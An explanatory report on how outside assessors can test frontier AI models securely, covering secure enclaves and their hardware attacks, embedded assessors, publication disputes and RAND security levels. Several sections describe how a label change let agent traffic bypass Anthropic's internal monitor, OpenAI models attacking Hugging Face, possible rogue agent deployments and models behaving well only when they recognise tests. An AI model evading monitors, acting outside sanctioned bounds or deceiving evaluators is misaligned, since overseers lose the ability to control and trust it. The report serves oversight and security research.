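Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. In its section on secure evaluation infrastructure, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a more general gap between what is already possible and what developers and assessors have put into practice.

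### The 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI

In an earlier trial in 2024, staff from OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI tested the same basic method, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret test. The enclave combined an H100 GPU with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud.

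With everyone on the same call, the two organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run the evaluation. They spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent, waiting for the enclave to receive the files, run the test and return the results, so a faster chip would have saved little time.

The trial used a public model and a public test, so nobody had to argue over real secrets. The assessor could also see the model's full architecture. Participants said they had to deal with too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The Gemini pilot improved on the trial mainly by protecting assets that their owners wanted to keep secret.

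### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, deal with a problem that the Gemini pilot left open, which is how customers can know that they are using the model that an assessor tested. Their system works in three stages:

1. The developer can compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
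2. The assessor's test runs on the model in an enclave. The enclave signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes it in a public log.
3. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which refuses to load weights whose hash does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that the customer can check.

The last stage would require developers to serve customers from enclaves too, which is a much larger commitment than setting one up for a test.

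Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could not use a GPU, so they ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, inside an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
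| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it made the test 2.2 times as expensive because it needed a larger machine. Running the test in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with a processor outside the enclave.

Most of this difference comes from the lack of a GPU, so the figures are of little use for estimating the overhead on a current system. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to as little as five times with a suitable GPU.

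Limited memory also affected the test results. The enclave ran a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight so that it would fit. This copy answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the version on the GPU. An assessor who tests a compressed copy could underestimate what the full model can do.

Schnabl and colleagues also consider running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to fake a result but easier to steal the secrets, because a thief only has to break one of the enclaves.

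### Letting internal signals out

These trials gave assessors only the model's answers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for deeper access, combined with limits on what may leave the protected environment. These limits are essential because the activations for a million tokens can take up more space than the weights.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more detailed grey-box design. The assessor requests particular signals through a standard interface and never receives the raw weights. A controlled exit limits how much of the model anyone could reconstruct from the data that leaves the enclave. The design has three versions, which place trust in different parties so that more developers might agree to take part. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the interface still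 needs to be built and tested.

Apollo Research has suggested a similar approach for testing unfinished versions of a model. MINT Research reports that Apollo would need to read raw chains of thought in bulk, and would limit the risk of leaks by working on the developer's machines with a cap on how fast data can leave.

Alejandro Tlaie, working with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, has tested whether the enclave part of such a design is practical. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the experiment. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in a good result. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It also used vllm-lens, a UK AISI tool that copies out a model's activations as it runs.

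The proposed system would let an assessor record activations, change the model's internal representations to see how this affects its behaviour, and calculate input gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the result. The assessor could also see which of the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, handled each token.

Running GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens took 33.4 per cent longer inside the enclave than outside it. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings from another set of runs:

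| Set-up | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step-by-step operation | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step-by-step operation with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token after a single command from the main processor. vllm-lens has to turn off this shortcut to copy out activations, so the processor must send a separate command for each operation. In an enclave, the processor and GPU must encrypt what they send each other, so the extra commands add more delay than they would outside one.

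The 38.3 per cent figure compares two slow runs. Reading activations inside an enclave took about 4.9 times as long as normal operation outside one (2.168 / 0.445). Most of that slowdown comes from the tool and would occur even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think they could reduce it by using step-by-step operation only for the layers under study.

For ordinary questions and answers, the overhead is much smaller. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5 per cent for the Gemini pilot, but they cite a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual overhead at 5 to 7 per cent and measured 6.7 per cent for GLM-5.1. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for running models privately, adds a single-digit percentage for its own security checks, on top of the hardware overhead.

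There is little independent evidence on how much enclaves slow computing. Tinfoil (2026) found almost no earlier public measurements beyond tests on a single GPU of the H100's generation, and none on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia has since reported "minimal performance overheads" on Blackwell. Even if the overhead were three times Nvidia's original figure, it would be a poor reason to reject enclaves for most tests.

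### What an enclave lets through

An enclave releases whatever the parties have approved, including anything that someone has hidden in it. If a program can return one of *K* possible results, each run can leak at most:

log₂ *K* bits

A score from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. A thief would need about 800 billion such scores to extract a one-terabyte model. Full written answers carry much more. Suppose an assessor takes away 10,000 answers of 4,000 bytes each, or 40 MB. Even if a malicious program replaced every answer with a piece of the weights, removing the whole model would take 25,000 such batches.

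The assessor's questions are much smaller than the model's weights. Ten thousand questions of 500 bytes each total only 5 MB, so a program could fit all of them into one batch of answers with room to spare. A cap on output therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the test. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem by sending the answers only to AVERI.

A size limit does not protect know-how either. An assessor who studies how a model uses its experts learns that the model has them, and probably how many. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may treat even the size of the weight file as sensitive.

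An enclave cannot protect results after they leave it. AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers to questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and from then on the security of those answers depended on AVERI's own systems. An assessor in this position still needs custody records, access controls and a deletion date.

Attestation shows which program an enclave is running, but not that the program is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. The chip could sign an accurate report, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. Similarly, if two parties had approved the version of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials, not knowing it had been tampered with, the enclave would have confirmed that it was running the software they approved.

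Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain advanced models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This seems too optimistic, because the chip measures software as it loads, and their own example of the remote login shows that code can change afterwards. Stopping a model in the middle of a test would require checks that continue while it runs.

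An enclave with no internet access would have stopped the models in Irregular's tests from attacking real companies. But a realistic hacking test could be harder to run in an enclave than the Gemini pilot was, because it may need a simulated network of many machines, while the pilot only had to exchange prompts and answers.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that enclaves depend on. Their targets include Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines, and Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs.

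| Attack | What it broke | Access the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and attestation for Nvidia GPUs | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation | Control of the server's firmware and software |
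| Mior (September 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation | Control of the server's software |
| DDRop (September 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, and Intel TDX including attestation | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Secrecy of data in AMD SEV-SNP enclaves | Privileged software on the server |

According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail mattered more than the two earlier attacks because it worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, which run the latest enclaves. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted a secret signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could produce valid-looking attestation reports for machines with no protection. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research.

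Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this type the responsibility of whoever runs the building. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products are not designed to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. A complete fix may need new chips in any case, because Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change how current processors encrypt memory. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still announced updates against a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

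The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. A victim might not notice such an attack, though, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made physical attacks more convenient by introducing a small, cheap device that someone can install in minutes and that runs at the memory's normal speed. The attacker also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). A dishonest cloud operator would have both physical access and control of the server, and an intelligence agency might get them by recruiting a technician and hacking the server.

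Attacks that need no physical access are harder for manufacturers to dismiss, because enclaves are supposed to resist a malicious operator's software. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about one such attack, Fabricked, in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and let a cloud host read and change an enclave's memory. AMD released updates for three generations of processors, and the researchers published their findings in April 2026.

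Less than five months later, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same part of AMD's processors. *SKYFALL* uses a different method to let privileged software recover data from inside AMD's enclaves, which works partly because earlier fixes left gaps. An update can fix a flaw of this kind, but only on machines whose owners install it. Each party should therefore require a minimum firmware version and check it in the attestation report before sending secrets.

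A genuine enclave does not protect data that goes to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects users to enclaves. An attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. The Gemini pilot also tied its connections to the attestation, but nobody has reported whether its method was vulnerable.

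These results weaken one of the main arguments for enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. TEE.fail and DDRop show that someone with physical access to the server can do it without the manufacturer's help. The Gemini pilot ran in a Google-controlled data centre and used Intel TDX, which both attacks broke.

Someone who extracts a signing key from one machine can also use it to impersonate an enclave elsewhere, so guarding only the machine that runs the test is not enough. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific chips at known locations. An AI developer and an assessor could do this easily, since they need only a few machines and can record each chip's identity in advance.

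Who hosts the enclave determines whose secrets are at greater risk. If the developer runs it, a physical attack mainly threatens the assessor's questions, because the developer already has the weights. If the assessor runs it, the attack threatens the weights. A developer cannot recall a stolen model, whereas an assessor can write new questions with some effort. It therefore makes sense for the developer to host the enclave or, if the questions are especially sensitive, to use a cloud company that neither side controls.

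In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated enclave-based evaluation as moderately feasible and estimated that it was one to four years away. It also warned that nobody knew how well existing systems would withstand attack and that new chips might be necessary. The Gemini pilot ran on existing chips 14 months later, and the attacks since then have shown that the warning was justified.

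### Cryptographic alternatives

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer or the people in the data centre. It lets a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The developer would normally still see the question, so this method doesn't keep the test confidential.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An assessor could send encrypted questions, the developer could run the model on them, and only the assessor could read the answers. This protects both sides' secrets, but it does not by itself prove which model the developer used.

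Zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption are too slow for testing large models. Schnabl and colleagues described zero-knowledge proofs for AI as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave approach, and Tlaie and Farrell judged homomorphic encryption far from ready for modern language models. Both assessments date from 2025, and the methods may have become faster since. A test that normally takes an hour would take almost six weeks if a method made the model 1,000 times slower, compared with about 64 minutes in an enclave with a 7 per cent overhead.

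## Assessors working inside the developer

Enclaves and encryption can protect a model during a test, but some risks depend on how the developer's staff use and supervise it. To find out whether anyone would notice a misbehaving AI agent, an assessor has to see the monitoring system, the alerts and the people who read them. The developer can allow this without handing anything over if the assessor's staff, known as embedded assessors, work in its offices and on its machines and leave the material there.

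### What embedded assessors can examine

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a model's final version come too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, long before any such test. Apollo adds that the danger depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and Apollo warns that a deceptive model that recognises an assessment could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

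Apollo wants assessors to have "employee-equivalent access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the access of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. An assessor with such access could attack the live monitoring system, read incident reports and interview engineers, but would not be entitled to see unrelated business plans. If the assessor asks for more, the developer should agree or give a specific reason for refusing.

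METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone testing the model through an API would probably have missed it.

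METR used this work in its Frontier Risk Report in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded in the May report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. The May report covered four companies, but METR had attacked the monitoring on site only at Anthropic, so its evidence about the other three companies' defences was presumably less direct.

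In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

### Who has agreed to host them

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside assessors employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says assessors should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

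OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internals. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire has a different role. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work.

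Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce acknowledges that the access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares OpenAI's terms with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

| Subject | Minimum in the open letter | Terms of OpenAI's pilots |
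|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work | Transluce can use selected models and records, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Conversations with staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees | Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
| Money | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other major business with the developer | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
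| Publication | Findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions on listed grounds | OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Board | Prompt and unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce gives its full findings to a board committee |
| Retaliation | Protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce lists no such protection |

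OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with embedded assessors (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What stays in the building and what leaves

When assessors work inside the developer, no additional organization holds the weights. The assessor doesn't need to keep a key to the model on its own systems, and the developer can log which files each person opens, end their access immediately and check anything they want to take away. A theft like the one at METR in March, when an attacker found a key on a researcher's personal server, would be much harder if the researcher could use the key only on the developer's devices.

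Embedded assessors learn more than remote ones. Apollo's six staff will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI between them, compared with 15 for METR's pilot at Anthropic. In that time they may overhear conversations about unrelated projects and pick up unwritten working methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating assessors away from such projects. They also point out that employees may tell an on-site assessor about concerns they have not raised with management, and a distant desk makes those chance conversations less likely.

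Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared assessors could take proprietary information to competitors. It also reported that one measure under discussion would stop assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR, which is working with both companies, would have to drop one of them. Outside assessors would also lose the ability to pool expertise across several developers, which Apollo Research describes as one of their advantages.

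A ban on individuals is more practical, but their colleagues could still pass on information. METR (2026) tries to prevent this with six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, which restrict what an assessor can do next. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded assessor could in some ways be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. That is plausible for one person on one assignment, but an assessor's job may involve visiting several competitors, which an employee's normally does not.

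Old accounts are easier to deal with because they can expire automatically when an assessment ends. But Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, so the developer would need to set regular dates on which each account closes unless someone renews it.

The arrangement is much worse for the assessor's secrets than for the developer's. Transluce can run some of its own tests at OpenAI, but it does so on OpenAI's devices, and the logs that protect OpenAI could also record Transluce's unpublished questions. An assessor that wants to reuse a secret test should run it in an enclave instead.

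### The source code review room

Patent lawsuits have a tested way to show secrets to someone the owner does not trust. A company may have to let its opponent's experts read its source code, even if the opponent is a competitor. Charnock and colleagues cite the practice of the federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley. The experts read the code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. They take no copies away, and every inspection is recorded.

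Working at a law firm protects the owner, because the experts do not walk past its engineers or see unrelated work, and gives the experts some distance from the people whose work they are examining. European banking inspections use a similar room, but on the bank's premises. The bank must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office with their own workstations. The inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them.

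A developer could set up a room like this for its most sensitive material, such as training code, security documents and raw reasoning traces. It might work as follows:

1. Assessors leave their phones outside and use computers with no internet connection.
2. The computers hold the agreed files and have enough processing power to run the model.
3. Assessors can bring in their own analysis software after a security check.
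4. They type their notes on the same computers, and a reviewer removes only the kinds of secret that both sides listed beforehand.
5. The log records who came in, what they opened and what they took out.

The log also creates a problem, because it shows the developer what the assessor is investigating. If an assessor opened the same alert 30 times, the developer's staff could guess what the assessor would criticise in the report and prepare a defence. A neutral third party could hold the log and release it only if one side suspects a leak.

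Some assessments need more than a reading room. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system, which read-only access would not have allowed. Live attacks can set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers label the assessor's traffic. Only a few people should be able to see the label, because if the staff who handle alerts know which ones are tests, the assessor cannot find out how they respond to real ones.

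The most important difference between an embedded assessment and a lawsuit is that a judge can order a company to produce something it would prefer to withhold, while an embedded assessor whose request is refused usually has to ask the developer again.

### How the host can influence an assessment

Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded assessors at work. An observer might catch someone photographing a screen, but would also learn which weaknesses the assessors were close to finding. Employees may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is listening. A security guard with no connection to the teams being assessed could watch for copying without sitting in on interviews.

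The developer can also limit whom the assessor meets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

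An assessor who may speak to only a few employees can easily miss the ones who know about a problem. Suppose three of a developer's 300 engineers know that a monitor often fails, and the assessor may speak to ten engineers. A random selection of ten would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. A well-meaning developer would improve those odds by choosing people who work on the monitor, but a developer with something to hide could leave out all three.

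Assessors working inside a developer need time and tools as much as permission to enter. During their six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so many records to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did obtain a fuller set of transcripts after asking, which would probably have taken longer from outside.

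The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the problem, and the think tank asks how to make sure that the results of such access are useful. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed answer is to test specific claims that the developer makes about safety. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
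- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Assessors who investigate specific claims like these can reach a clearer result than they would from a general visit. One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use. If Apollo found no attempts, the strength of that evidence would depend on how much it had searched, so it would need to report the number of records and the share of internal use they represented. Apollo also warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

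An assessor may also soften its criticism to keep its access. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research. METR has still published awkward findings. In November, it released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern among people in the field about how close companies were to AI that builds better AI by itself.

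### The dispute over publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required an assessor to submit any publication based on its work for the company's written approval. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication.

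The companies were apparently less generous in private negotiations. Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The talks were still changing quickly, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what assessors accepted.

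The companies' concern is reasonable, since nobody can withdraw a trade secret after publication. But both companies may soon go public at very high valuations, as Reuters pointed out, and this also gives them a reason to suppress bad news. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

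In the September letter, assessors had already asked for full editorial control. Its signatories, who include the heads of AVERI and Transluce, would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

Transluce accepted less favorable terms in November. It has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any "non-public information", which could cover almost everything Transluce's staff see on site. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because the public has almost no other way to learn about such models. Transluce can still report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

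Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing mistaken gossip, but it also lets the developer veto some true statements that nobody can document.

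The new terms are still a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, mainly because readers can find out about the restrictions.

### When a redaction hides a finding

Charnock and colleagues hold that redactions should protect sensitive information and should not conceal findings just because they are unfavourable. One sentence can contain both a secret and a finding, so the assessor and the developer have to separate them. It helps to ask whether the developer would want to remove the same detail from a favourable report, and whether readers would still learn what went wrong and how serious it was. Here are three invented examples:

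| Sentence in the draft | Redaction that protects a secret | Redaction that hides a finding |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor missed 40 of 100 attacks because it skips files above a certain size." | Remove the reason until the developer fixes the fault | Remove the number of missed attacks |
| "A reward for brief answers taught the model to conceal its reasoning." | Replace the description of the reward with "a training incentive" | Remove the statement that the model concealed its reasoning |
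| "Staff ignored 300 alerts about a customer's account for a week." | Remove anything that identifies the customer | Remove the whole sentence as confidential business information |

The middle example is the hardest, because the cause of the problem is itself a training secret. Other developers might be making the same mistake, and a vague description would not help them find it. The assessor could ask the developer to share the details privately with its competitors' safety teams, but the developer might well refuse.

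Neither side is well placed to settle such disputes alone. The developer has an interest in hiding criticism, while the assessor may not know which details would help a competitor. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so it can see what would be withheld from the public, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

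Another assessor could review the redactions instead. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review discussed the redactions in the public version. This works only for material that the full report contains. For a different Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

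The best choice is probably a neutral person whom both sides appoint before the work begins, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser. This person could follow the European Medicines Agency's approach to drug companies' reports. Under that approach, the company must justify each redaction and someone else decides. The developer should have a fixed period to give its reasons, after which the assessor can publish. As Charnock and colleagues recommend, the assessor should also tell readers whether any redaction matters to its conclusions.

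A neutral referee would be of little use if the developer could cancel the assessment. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it after a very bad result. If a contract includes one, the assessor should at least have the right to announce that the developer withdrew and to say whether the developer had already seen the draft report.

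## Security duties of assessors under contract, standards and law

Assessors who work on a developer's premises rely on the developer's guards, machines and logs, but those who work from their own offices have to provide their own security. Contracts mostly determine how good that security must be, because industry standards are at an early stage and there is little law on assessors.

### RAND's five security levels

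*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes how well an organisation must guard a model's weights to stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
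| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of sensitive actions, monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the organisation's own staff | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, secure enclaves |
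| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels but not on the highest. Some thought the measures for security level 3 (SL3) would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A contract that demanded only "SL3" would therefore leave the parties to argue about what it meant.

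The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. If a developer allowed 20 people, an assessment team of six would take up nearly a third of the places. RAND suggests restrictive software interfaces to ease this conflict between security and getting work done.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A cross-industry group, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

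The draft would make deep assessments much harder. An assessor without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort in any area connected to the protected network. Software that works directly on the weights, including tools for studying a model's internals, would have to pass testing and be digitally signed before anyone could run it. The draft would also ban interactive coding on the protected network. Researchers usually explore a model by running some code, looking at the result and changing the code, and every change would have to wait for approval.

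Assessors could also lose control of their secret tests. The draft requires the developer to screen all incoming data, including evaluation data, for attempts to manipulate a model. A safety test may contain such attempts on purpose, so the screening software would probably flag it, and the developer's staff might then read the questions. The assessor and developer would need to agree on a neutral reviewer before the test arrived.

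Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. If they can't, an assessor might need government clearances for its staff, which could be difficult for a team from several countries.

RAND's original security levels cover only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Some of this knowledge can leak through "only a brief conversation or an observed screen", so an assessor needs security rules even if it never holds a model.

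### The weakest holder

Since a thief can target the least secure holder, the weights are roughly only as safe as the lowest level among the *n* organisations that hold them:

*s* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *sₙ*)

If a developer at SL4 sends a copy of a model to an assessor at SL2, the model has only SL2 protection. RAND lists attacking less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and from SL3 upwards it expects suppliers' security to be commensurate with that of the organisation they supply.

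A small non-profit will struggle to meet that expectation. Even SL2 calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, which is over a tenth of the staff at an assessor with 40 employees. The assessor could instead put people on call or hire a monitoring company, but that company would then have access to the assessor's systems too. SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies.

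A small assessor has some advantages because it has fewer people to vet and doesn't need to keep a model online for millions of customers. It could keep sensitive documents on a disconnected computer in a locked room. But running a frontier model takes many expensive chips, and the assessor would have to protect those machines too.

The rule about the weakest holder applies separately to each asset. If the assessor holds only transcripts and a login, its poor security endangers those but need not expose weights on the developer's servers. Keeping the weights away from a small assessor is therefore usually more sensible than bringing its whole organisation up to SL4. The assessor still needs good protection for raw reasoning traces and for logins to models with safeguards turned off. SL3 seems a reasonable goal for these because it covers attacks by criminals and dishonest employees, though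 it might not stop a state.

### What contracts can require

Few contracts between developers and assessors are public. The excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 cover confidentiality and publication. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to follow strict data-handling rules, sign confidentiality agreements and control access to what they receive. It also expects "sufficient security guarantees", especially if a developer shares a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. It does not define "sufficient", so each contract has to specify the security required.

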